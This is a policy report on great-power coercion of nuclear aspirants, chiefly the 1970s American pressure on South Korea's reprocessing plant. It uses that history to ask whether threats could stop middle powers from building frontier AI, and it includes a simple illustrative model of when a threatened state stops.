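# Great-power pressure on nuclear aspirants and what it implies for stopping national AI projects

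## Nuclear programmes, frontier AI projects and the meaning of coercion

For most of the nuclear age, the United States has pressed friends and enemies alike not to build nuclear weapons, with mixed results. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave up their weapons work under this pressure in the 1970s and 1980s. North Korea endured decades of sanctions and threats and built a bomb anyway. In late November 2026 its leader, Kim Jong Un, toured nuclear plants and called for more warheads, having ignored an overture from President Donald Trump, according to Euronews (*North Korea's Kim calls for more warheads in tour of nuclear plants*, 2026). Iran falls somewhere in between. In 2015 it agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, but after the United States withdrew from the agreement, Iran resumed expanding the work it had limited.

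Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, sort the cases in much the same way. They list South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that Washington succeeded in "coercing or persuading" out of their programmes, and Iran and North Korea among the states whose programmes it only constrained, through deals. The phrase "coercing or persuading" does not separate the two, and when an ally gives way, it is often hard to tell how much the threat contributed to its decision.

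Some writers on AI policy now discuss whether threats could hold back national projects to build the most capable AI systems, and they start from an analogy with nuclear weapons. Judging that analogy requires knowing what the nuclear disputes were about.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. Getting enough of it is the largest technical hurdle to building a bomb, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101*. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239.

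Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of the same element. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and it is difficult and expensive because the two forms have almost the same chemical and physical properties. According to *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009), uranium for ordinary power reactors is usually enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium to 90 percent or more. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more can make a weapon if the builders have enough of it and the necessary skill.

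These percentages are misleading because most of the enrichment work comes at the low end. Of a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 860 of the uranium-238 atoms to reach 5 percent, about 965 in total to reach 20 percent, and then only about 27 more to reach 90 percent. (This is a rough guide, because it assumes that no uranium-235 is lost.) The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the effort of reaching weapons grade. A country with a large civilian enrichment industry has therefore already done much of what a bomb requires.

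Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it when neutrons strike uranium fuel, and a state that wants to use it must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The chemistry is well established and easier than enrichment, since plutonium and uranium are different elements. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remotely operated equipment. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons suit plutonium production better than most, and North Korea has a graphite reactor at Yongbyon.

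Both technologies have civilian uses, and most of the disputes arise from this. The operators of a commercial enrichment plant can reconfigure it to make bomb material. A government that orders a reprocessing plant can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants to recycle fuel. The American dispute with South Korea was over a reprocessing plant, and the one with Iran was mostly over enrichment. The equipment did not establish what either government meant to do with it.

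### What the treaty forbids and what inspectors see

The main legal barrier is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In exchange, the treaty affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

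The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing as such, so a member can come close to a bomb while keeping its obligations. The treaty also sets no penalty for breaking them, and enforcement has fallen to states that cared enough to make threats. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to uphold the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

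Safeguards work like an audit. A state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the treaty's inspectorate, and inspectors check the declaration. They compare a plant's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to an IAEA report of February 2026, the agency aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month.

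Inspectors learn little about undeclared material by auditing what a state has declared. Routine inspections under the basic agreement cover only the points in a plant through which nuclear material should flow. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with a day's notice and sometimes with two hours', and take environmental samples elsewhere. Many states have accepted it, but the NPT does not require it.

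All of this depends on the state letting inspectors in. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran has not let inspectors return to any of them. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that, as of mid-November 2026, the agency did not know exactly where that plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to readmit the inspectors, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency describes safeguards as an early warning and a trigger for responses by others. It can report a problem, but it relies on other governments to make a state stop.

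### Threats, promises and force

Coercion means using threats of harm to change what another state chooses to do. Most of the vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, author of *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Biddle (2020) explains it for non-academic readers in *Coercion Theory*. The target of coercion can still refuse, which Biddle thinks makes coercion hard even for very strong states. Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, such as driving a tank through a fence, where the owner's wishes make no difference.

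Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, as when a sign in a window advertises a burglar alarm. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what is already under way. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their military operations in Egypt. American pressure on North Korea since the 1990s is another example, as Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies notes in NIDS (2019). Compellence is generally harder, because a deterred state can carry on as before and pretend it never wanted to act, whereas a compelled state has to give something up where others can see it. The best-known nuclear cases are mostly compellence. A threat against a national AI project would be deterrence if the country had not yet begun the project, and compellence if it had.

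Denial means withholding what a project needs, to make it less likely to succeed. In 2025, for example, the United States began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China, though it later reversed the decision. Military writers use the word slightly differently, for a threat to defeat an attack rather than punish the attacker afterwards, but the underlying idea is still that the effort is not worth making because it will fail. Denial can work even if a government wants its project as much as ever, because the government may still lack the parts. Withholding the parts is therefore not strictly coercion, although threatening to withhold them is. In practice, one act often both denies and coerces, since a stopped shipment slows the work and gives the buyer a reason to bargain.

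Assurance is the promise that Pauly states as "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat". A threat gives a state no reason to comply if the state expects to be punished either way. Pauly argues that scholars and governments have neglected assurance in favour of making threats bigger and more believable. Assurance differs, in Pauly's account, from a bribe, which adds a benefit, and from an ally's pledge of defence. This last distinction is somewhat less clear for South Korea and Taiwan, because the state threatening them was also their protector, and its pledge of defence was among the things they could lose.

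Threats work less often than one might expect from the difference in strength between the two sides. Pauly cites three tallies of American threats, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five studies, which found that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. It would be wrong to read these rates as the odds for the next case.

Classifying a threat as successful requires judgement. Pauly includes partial concessions, and success also requires that the target would not have changed course without the threat, which nobody can observe directly. The tallies also omit any government that foresaw the punishment and avoided doing anything that would prompt a threat.

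### Frontier AI and the states that might build it

A frontier AI project is an effort to build general-purpose AI models as capable as the best in the world. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training run adjusts using enormous quantities of data. The work requires specialised chips in data centres (together known as compute), a great deal of electricity, skilled researchers and money. It also increasingly requires AI coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. A developer without good agents is at a disadvantage.

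Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, according to *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026). In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, backed by up to 10 billion euros of public money.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt an open-weight model without having trained it, because the developer publishes the weights. Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier are available at very low cost, which, as Brookings points out, weakens the commercial case for building another. Publishing the weights also limits what denial can achieve, because no government can recall copies that others already hold.

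"Middle power" is a contested term. Here it means a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test, under which an AI middle power hosts no developer that has trained a frontier model. It defines the frontier by a threshold in Californian law of 10^26 computing operations. Its boundary cases are France, home of the developer Mistral, and Canada, home of Cohere. This test suits a study of regulation but would be awkward here, because a country whose project succeeded would no longer count as a middle power.

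Japan has the most concrete of the current plans. Its Noetra initiative, with investment from 44 companies and organisations, intends to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to develop models for robotics and industry. If each chip sustained 10^15 useful operations a second, the cluster would pass the Californian threshold in about six weeks. This suggests that a well-funded middle power could reach the legal threshold, although doing so would not make the resulting model one of the world's best, and Noetra is not aiming to build a general-purpose rival to the American models. South Korea pays domestic consortia to compete in building national models. The research group Epoch AI's list of notable models includes eight Korean models from 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

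None of these countries is at the frontier now. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that none can feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending, and recommends that they specialise, align with a superpower, pool their efforts or hedge. So the case in which a rival must stop a middle power from reaching frontier AI is still hypothetical. It could become real if costs fell, several countries pooled their resources, or one decided that dependence had become intolerable.

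### The question

A great power might have more than one reason to stop such a project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear that a state that alone had AI better than humans at most cognitive tasks could gain a decisive and lasting advantage over all others, even nuclear-armed ones. Another fear is that the builders would lose control of the AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines a proposal under which states would hold one another back by threatening to sabotage advanced AI projects, and finds that it requires some shared beliefs. A government has to think others are likely to act against its project, and it probably will only if it believes they see frontier AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance.

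That discussion mostly concerns rivals of comparable strength. The nuclear record is more useful for understanding unequal pairs, in which a great power threatens a weaker state, whether or not that state depends on it. Some of the same forms of pressure are already foreseeable in AI. Brookings expects that even a modest joint effort by middle powers could lead Washington to threaten conditions on chip licences or use its security relationships to discourage the middle powers.

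Whether a great power could use threats to keep a middle power from building frontier AI may depend on how far the target relies on it for trade and defence, on whether the target's rulers fear for their survival, or on whether they believe the threat and the promise that goes with it. What they would lose by stopping also matters, since a government gains by giving way only if the punishment it avoids is worse than what it gives up. Whether a great power would be justified in making such threats is a separate question that the behaviour of Seoul or Pyongyang cannot settle.

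## When a threat makes stopping the better choice

A government under threat can continue its project and risk the punishment, or it can stop, give up whatever the project would have brought, and possibly be punished anyway. The stopping condition is a short inequality that holds when stopping is the better choice. It is an illustration made up for this report, with invented numbers in arbitrary units, so it can show how the considerations fit together but cannot predict what any real government will do.

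Four quantities go into it, all of them as the threatened state sees them:

- L is the loss the great power threatens to inflict.
- q is the chance of suffering that loss if the state continues.
- r is the chance of suffering it even if the state stops.
- V is the expected value of the project, leaving the punishment aside.

A state that continues can expect V − q × L. A state that stops has no project, but still runs some risk, so it can expect −r × L. Stopping is better when

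(q − r) × L > V

The left side is the punishment that the state avoids by stopping.

V equals s × B − k, where s is the chance that the project succeeds, B is the value of success, and k is the remaining cost.

Suppose success is worth 20, its probability is 0.5, and the remaining cost is 2. Then V is 0.5 × 20 − 2, or 8. The great power threatens a loss of 12, and the state puts the chance of suffering it at 0.8 if it continues and 0.1 if it stops. Stopping therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.7 × 12, or 8.4. This is slightly more than V, so the state stops.

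Now suppose the state comes to suspect that the great power will punish it even if it stops, and r rises to 0.4. The threat is as large and as believable as before, but stopping now avoids a loss of only 4.8, so the state continues. Making the threat more believable would not be enough, because stopping would avoid only 7.2 even if punishment for continuing were certain. With believability unchanged, the threatened loss would have to rise from 12 to more than 20. But a government facing a threat that much larger may well conclude that its enemy wants more than an end to the project, which would raise r again.

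Denial can lead the state to stop even if it trusts the great power no more than before. If export controls cut the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, V falls to 4. Stopping still avoids only 4.8, but that now exceeds V, so the state stops.

The condition suggests another reason why compellence is harder than deterrence. Because k counts only the cost still to come, money already spent no longer matters. In the first example, once the state has paid half of the cost, V is 9, and a threat worth 8.4 no longer stops the project, though it would have at the outset. Technical progress has the same effect by raising s.

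### What moves the terms

Dependence raises L, since a state that relies on a great power for its defence or trade has more to lose. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* gives an example from June 1945. French troops had occupied a corner of northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, which gave the troops no attack to resist. By Schelling's account, the French depended absolutely on those supplies, and the message worked.

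Regime insecurity makes stopping less attractive in two ways. Rulers who fear that a foreign power will overthrow them have more use for a weapon that might prevent it, so B is higher. They are also likely to think that the foreign power will keep trying to overthrow them whether or not they pursue the weapon, so r is higher too.

A protector's competing interests lower q. If the protector needs the weaker state's bases, or its help against a common enemy, carrying out the threat would hurt the protector as well, and the weaker state knows this. Domestic politics can also lower q when the weaker state has influential supporters in the protector's capital.

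The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) draws much the same requirements from academic work on deterrence. Sanctions must be a credible threat, they must outweigh the benefits of seeking the weapon, and the government must believe that it will be spared if it holds back. Like Pauly, CNAS considers the last requirement neglected. It argues that the United States badly damaged the credibility of its promises over three decades through its dealings with Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. If that is right, r may be high for the next state before any dispute with it begins.

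### The promise inside a threat

Schelling argued in the 1960s that every threat needs a matching assurance, because its purpose is to give someone a choice. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener understands that stopping means no shot. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, adds that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but "gives him no choice". Schelling once half persuaded one of his children to behave by hinting at his anger, but another child pointed out that he was already angry. In the terms used here, r had risen to equal q, so the threat no longer gave the child a reason to behave.

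Assurances are easier to make credible with deterrence, because each day that the other side stays behind the line and nobody shoots is evidence that the promise will be kept. Compellence usually has no such record. Schelling imagines telling an opponent to move back a mile or be shot. The opponent has to believe both that moving will prevent the shot and that no demand for a second mile will follow. Only a long history of kept promises could establish that in advance, and great powers seldom have one with the states they threaten most.

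A high r can make a threat backfire, not just fail. Writing about surprise attack, Schelling observed that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. The same reasoning applies to a state that wants a weapon for protection. A high r weakens its reason to stop, and if it expects to be punished with an attack that a weapon could deter, B rises too.

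### Why allies may give way more readily

A state's fear that giving in will bring more demands depends on who is making the demand. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (1999) argues that conflict expectations (how likely two states think they are to have further serious disputes) explain both who makes threats and who yields to them. He starts by contrasting two cases.

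After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that cost Iraq roughly half its pre-war national product. Iraq did not give up any Kuwaiti territory until an American-led coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. The measure was much milder and the United States acted alone, but a new Israeli government agreed to the freeze in August 1992.

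In Drezner's explanation, a state that gives in to a threat risks more than the immediate concession, because it may be weaker in the next dispute and may gain a reputation for yielding. This matters a great deal to an adversary, which expects many more disputes. An ally expects few, so it can attend mainly to what it would gain or lose in the current one. Expecting further conflict also makes a great power readier to threaten an adversary, even if doing so would hurt the great power considerably. It will threaten an ally only when the ally would suffer much more than it would. Threats between adversaries are therefore more common than threats between allies, but they extract less.

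The harm from looking weak should be added to V on the right side of the stopping condition. The margin in the first example was only 0.4, so even a small harm to reputation would have kept the project going.

The theory seems plausible, but the opening pair of cases gives it little support. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused the American terms and then lost an election, partly because of that refusal. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, made the concession, so the pressure worked through Israeli voters, and Iraq had no equivalent. Drezner also mentions that after the war the sanctions came with new demands and an unstated wish to see Saddam Hussein removed. A ruler who thinks sanctions will last until he falls has little reason to comply, whatever he expects of later disputes. Iraq may therefore have defied the sanctions as much because it lacked assurance that complying would end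 them as because of its conflict expectations.

Drezner's statistical tests from the 1990s offer broader support for the theory. But the theory itself is a reason to be cautious about success rates with allies. If great powers threaten an ally only when it is very exposed, the recorded threats against allies are the ones most likely to succeed, so they do not show that a typical ally would give way.

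Another selection effect hides some successes. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a state which would rather concede than bear sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Most successful coercion should then end at the threat stage, and a study that counts only imposed sanctions will miss it.

### Three nuclear cases compared

Robert Reardon's doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Nuclear Bargaining* (2010), applies a related theory to nuclear weapons. It treats both threats and rewards as ways of linking the nuclear question to something else the target cares about, such as trade, loans or defence. Such a link works only if the threat or reward matters more to the target than what it would give up by complying. The target must also believe that complying will not give an adversary a lasting advantage, and that nobody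 is extorting it.

Extortion here means a threat made only to extract a concession, which the great power would prefer not to carry out even if the target refused. States resist extortion, even when resisting does them great harm, because giving in once invites another demand. A warning is easier to believe when the great power would want to carry it out if the target refused. For example, if an ally builds its own bomb, its protector may have less interest in keeping troops there, and saying so in advance is closer to an explanation than to blackmail. The protector's promise to stay if the ally stops is also easier to believe, because stopping removes the protector's reason to leave.

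All of this makes threats more effective against allies than against adversaries. A great power has many existing ties with an ally that it can threaten to cut. Against an adversary it may have only force and multilateral sanctions, which are costly to use, so threats to use them are harder to believe. It can still offer an adversary a lot, including trade, diplomatic recognition or a promise not to attack. Reardon expects these offers to help officials who favour a settlement, and threats to help their hardline opponents.

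Reardon tested the theory by comparing North Korea, South Korea and Libya, and by comparing the effects of different American policies within each country. Reardon also traced how each government reached its decisions, as far as the records allowed. Threats and sanctions worked only on South Korea, the only American ally of the three. Even there, they stopped particular purchases and activities without ending the government's interest in a weapon. In North Korea and Libya, they produced defiance and sometimes escalation. Inducements worked in all three countries, by Reardon's count, and in South Korea they brought a more lasting settlement than threats and sanctions did.

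Reardon describes the three cases as a "plausibility probe", meant to find out whether the theory deserves a larger test, and that seems about right. The most serious limitation is that South Korea was both an ally of the United States and extremely dependent on it for defence and for much of its foreign capital. L therefore explains South Korea's compliance as well as conflict expectations do. Separating the two explanations would require a case involving an ally that could do without American support, or an adversary that needed it.

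The success of the inducements is also less clear than the count suggests. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement, but the agreement collapsed, and the country tested a bomb in 2006. In South Korea, the lasting settlement came after the president who had started the programme was assassinated and a general took power in a coup. The general badly needed American recognition. Reardon thinks this change of leader, which American policy did not cause, mattered more than anything Washington did.

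Part of the inducement offered to Libya was relief from sanctions, which a government can offer only if sanctions are already in place. Reardon replies that other rewards would have worked just as well, but this is hard to verify. Newnham, in *North Korea, Libya, and Iran*, reports that most observers credited a slow campaign that combined sanctions and incentives.

The comparisons over time within a single country are more persuasive. In the crisis of 1992 to 1994, North Korea's bargaining position hardly changed as American threats grew, and the final agreement resembled what it had asked for all along. This is decent evidence that the threats did not force the freeze. But without any threats, the United States might not have made the same offer, or North Korea might have found it less attractive.

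More than a decade after Reardon's dissertation, Petrovics (2021) observed in *The Right Tool* that scholars had still not compared the available policies systematically, and warned that some policies might encourage the programmes they were meant to stop.

### The trouble with threatening to leave

A protector's most powerful threat is to withdraw its protection, but a state that loses its protector has more need of a weapon of its own. The threat therefore raises both L and B.

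Suppose the threatened loss of 12 in the first example is the loss of the protector, and that a weapon worth 20 to a protected state would be worth 25 to an abandoned one. A state that continues expects abandonment with a chance of 0.8, so on average it values a weapon at 24. This raises V from 8 to 10, while stopping still avoids only 8.4, so the state continues. But if losing the protector would cost 16 instead of 12, stopping would avoid 11.2 and the state would stop. The outcome depends on how dangerous the years without a protector would be before a weapon was ready, compared with how much the weapon would help afterwards.

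In June 1975 South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, said publicly that if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection, his country would do everything it could to defend itself, including developing nuclear weapons if necessary. According to Reardon, doubts about that protection after the American failure in Vietnam had helped start the weapons programme. When President Jimmy Carter planned to bring American troops home in 1977, officials in Seoul again hinted that they might build a bomb. Because Carter had not made the withdrawal conditional on South Korea's nuclear behaviour, it gave Seoul a reason to want a weapon but no incentive to give up the idea.

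A protector can reduce the problem by making clear that it will leave only if the ally builds a weapon, and by strengthening its commitment in the meantime. This lowers r and may also lower B, since a well-protected state has less use for a bomb. A protector can also try withholding loans or reactor technology first, which raises the cost of continuing without making the ally less safe. Withholding the technology may also slow the weapons work. American officials dealing with South Korea planned to try economic threats before military ones.

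Reassurance still has limits, because a protector that promises never to leave gives up its best threat. But if it talks about leaving too often, the ally may decide that it will eventually need its own weapon. Reardon's evidence suggests that the United States struck this balance in 1975 and 1976 with an ally that had very few alternatives. A richer ally with its own arms industry might draw a different conclusion from the same statements.

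### Pride, divided governments and mistakes

The stopping condition treats a state as one person weighing gains against losses. Adjusting the numbers can account for some of what this leaves out. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, seems to have wanted a nuclear weapon more for prestige than for safety, and prestige can count as part of B. Pride is harder to account for when the threat itself provokes it. A project that few people cared about can become a matter of national honour once a foreign government demands its end. Raising L then also raises B, so a larger threat may make stopping less likely.

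Governments are also divided. Drezner assumes that each acts as a single rational actor, which keeps the model simple, but a finance ministry that depends on foreign loans and an army that wants a deterrent will value a project differently. Reardon's theory depends on such disagreements. A threat can make stopping better for the country as a whole and still fail because the people who would bear the loss have no say. It can also succeed by frightening one influential group. Reardon suspects that in South Korea, Park's personal commitment was so strong that no amount of domestic opposition could have permanently ended the programme while Park ruled.

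Finally, q and r are beliefs, which can be wrong. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1975 under American pressure but continued its weapons work. Reardon takes this as a sign that its leaders did not yet understand how determined Washington was. Great powers misjudge too, and they cannot tell from a refusal whether the target doubted the threat or the promise. These doubts call for nearly opposite remedies, since a show of strength that makes a threat more believable can make a promise to hold back less believable. In 1994 American officials feared that their push for sanctions would provoke North Korea, so they reinforced their troops in the region. The North Korean government took the reinforcements as a military threat.

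## South Korea: a dependent ally gives up a plutonium plant

American officials argued for more than a year about how to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant, and the United States has since declassified many of their cables and memoranda. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) collects the early ones for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Korean record is much thinner. It is unclear what became of President Park Chung-hee's papers after his assassination in 1979, so accounts of what he wanted rely on interviews, American intelligence and what Korean officials told foreigners at the time.

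### Doubts about the protector

Early in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there. Park objected strongly. South Korean soldiers were fighting beside Americans in Vietnam, and North Korea had become more aggressive. In January 1968 its commandos had raided the Blue House, the president's residence in Seoul, and days later its forces had seized an American ship, the *Pueblo*. The United States had not retaliated for the seizure, or for North Korea's attack on an American spy plane in 1969. In 1971 Nixon opened contacts with China without consulting Seoul. Burr cites the historian Se Young Jang, who concludes that Park thought Washington might abandon South Korea if its wider strategy required it.

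The weapons programme, called Project 890, grew out of these doubts, though accounts differ on when it began. Burr places it in the early 1970s. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) summarises a 1978 CIA report that dates Park's authorisation to late 1974, although a physicist and an explosives technician had been working on a bomb design since 1972. By mid-1975 about fifty people were designing a warhead at the Agency for Defense Development, a military research body. The CIA thought that squabbling and incompetence had limited their progress. A larger team, which had more than 250 people by mid-1976, was rebuilding the Nike Hercules, an American air-defence missile, to hit ground targets in North Korea.

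The programme also needed plutonium. In January 1972 South Korea approached American and Japanese firms about reprocessing, but American opposition discouraged the attempt. That May a delegation of Korean scientists went to France, according to the chronology in the Wilson Center's *After Détente* (2011). The two sides signed a memorandum in October 1974. On 12 April 1975 South Korea contracted with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a pilot plant, according to Choi and Lee's *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (2024), which draws on Korean archives. By an American estimate, a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

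In the summer of 1974 American diplomats began to suspect a weapons programme. The embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. In November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger received a special report that Park had spoken to Korean journalists of ordering bombs by 1977. The same month a French diplomat confirmed the negotiations over the plant. By January 1975 the intelligence agencies had concluded that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. In March the State Department decided to "inhibit to the fullest possible extent" any Korean nuclear explosive, and the ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, advised it to avoid "pussy-footing".

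South Korea's first concession, joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came quickly and was made mostly to Canada. South Korea wanted to buy a Canadian CANDU power reactor, which runs on natural uranium and makes it easier to divert plutonium-bearing fuel than the usual American design does. Canada would not sell the reactor unless South Korea joined the treaty. South Korea's National Assembly, which had put off ratification since 1968, approved the treaty in March 1975, and ratification was complete in April. Canadian diplomats told the Americans that Park had agreed largely because of Canadian pressure. They had an interest in saying so, but *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a July memorandum to Kissinger from Lodal and Elliott of the National Security Council staff, gave the same explanation. Ratification did not require South Korea to give up the reprocessing plant, and Korean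 officials later argued that they should be allowed to have it because they had accepted safeguards.

### The levers

The most specific threat was that South Korea would be denied financing for a reactor. It had applied to the Export-Import Bank, the US government agency that finances exports, for help buying Kori-2, its second American-built power reactor. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, written in the summer of 1975 by the State Department officials Habib, Vest and Lord, put the package at $249 million: a loan of $132 million and $117 million in further credits and guarantees. That June, Thomas Rees, chairman of the responsible House subcommittee, had warned the bank that Congress would probably find the financing inadvisable unless South Korea promised not to acquire a reprocessing plant under its exclusive control.

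Rees's letter made the threat easy to believe, because the State Department could truthfully tell Seoul that Congress was unlikely to approve the money. It did not have to convince Seoul that it was willing to hurt an ally. Saint-Gobain had also spent only about $4 million on the plant so far, roughly a sixtieth of the credits at stake. And the bank mattered to far more than one reactor. By 1982 it had provided $3.6 billion for projects in South Korea, $2.5 billion of it for Westinghouse's nuclear contracts (Multinational Monitor, 1982). But carrying out the threat would also have lost Westinghouse a sale, and French firms were already discussing reactors with Seoul. In *Korean Reprocessing*, the memorandum on which Kissinger finally acted, Habib and Lord (1975) conceded that other suppliers weakened American leverage.

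The second lever was the right to forbid reprocessing of American-supplied fuel. In June 1975 Washington told Seoul that their existing nuclear agreement gave the United States this veto. Lodal and Elliott privately called that a "tortured interpretation", but South Korea accepted it within weeks. Canada secured a similar veto over fuel from its own reactors. If the plant had been built, it could lawfully have processed almost none of the fuel in the country.

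The veto was a limited form of denial because it withheld only permission. The spent fuel would still have been in South Korea, where a government prepared to break its agreements could have used it. American officials worried most about that case, which is why South Korea's offer to let American inspectors into the plant did not sway them. The acting head of the State Department's scientific bureau told a Korean official that the concern was a "plutonium facility physically present" in the country, however good the safeguards.

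Canada refused to sell South Korea a research reactor of the kind that India had used to make plutonium for its 1974 test, which closed one route to a bomb. It also used the possible cancellation of the CANDU sale as a threat. In July 1975 the U.S. Embassy in Seoul reported the Canadian ambassador's view that the sale might be cancelled if South Korea could not adequately explain the French plant. Sneider wanted to use this opening to press South Korea to cancel the plant at once.

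Only France could withhold the plant, and it was reluctant to do so openly. A senior French nuclear official told the Americans that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided someone reimbursed Saint-Gobain. Lodal and Elliott could not find a good way for the United States to pay, because Congress would see it as buying France off. The State Department expected South Korea to bear the cost, and did not think a few million dollars would matter to a government with so much more at stake.

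France had political reasons for wanting South Korea to be the one to cancel. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's nuclear force. But the French atomic energy commission and its Gaullist allies, who favoured nuclear exports and independence from Washington, wanted the sale. According to Choi and Lee, Giscard could not break the contract under American pressure without provoking the commission and the Gaullists, so France asked Washington to make South Korea withdraw.

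### What officials said about the alliance

The documents from 1975 are more cautious than popular accounts, which often say that the United States threatened to abandon South Korea, and than Hayes and Moon, who write that it threatened to "rupture the security alliance". The approach that Habib and Lord recommended in November explicitly excluded threats to the political and security relationship, breach of existing fuel contracts and a complete end to private nuclear trade. But the talking points attached to their memorandum warned that a Korean ability to separate plutonium could "seriously affect our political and security relationships".

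Ambassador Sneider had already gone further in conversation. In October, according to a telegram from U.S. Embassy Seoul, he said that Congress might react in many other areas where South Korea needed American support. The South Korean government depended on American troops and would have understood the implication. The wording let U.S. officials describe the loss of support as a consequence they feared, without promising to impose it. It also reduced the risk, discussed earlier, that a threat to leave would strengthen the case for a bomb.

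In an earlier version of their memorandum, Lodal and Elliott complained that the State Department had simply assumed it could press South Korea on reprocessing without affecting the defence relationship. They also thought that Park's basic reasons for wanting a weapon would remain even if the plant were cancelled.

Someone may have made a blunter threat. Part of the record of Park's August 1975 meeting with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is still secret, and key discussions from that winter were secret when Burr compiled the collection. Hayes and Moon report that American officials later told their senior Korean counterparts directly that the programme endangered the alliance. The evidence indicates that the United States gave a serious warning about the alliance, but does not show that it ever set a date or a condition for leaving.

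### Two refusals and a cancellation

In August 1975 Sneider first asked South Korea to cancel the plant. The science minister, Choi Hyung-sup, expressed surprise and called it a "learning tool". On 8 September the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, rejected the request. Lho said that South Korea could not cancel and keep its credibility with France, and that even Japan was doing the same thing without having ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sneider replied that South Korea was now putting the Kori-2 loan at risk.

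The complaint about Japan was awkward for Washington because Japan was buying a much larger plant from France and the United States had not objected. American officials answered that Japan had a bigger nuclear industry and had made its plans when reprocessing looked more economical. Sneider added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border between the two Koreas. Washington had to consider how North Korea, China and the Soviet Union would respond in South Korea's case. These differences were real, but Sneider reported that the unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

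In October the State Department took its case to the Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, who argued that the plant was too small to make material for weapons. After hearing the 20-kilogram estimate, Hahm called the point "devastating" and admitted that cancellation might be necessary if Washington insisted. But on 23 October Lho told Sneider that South Korea had decided it would be impossible to cancel the contract at that stage.

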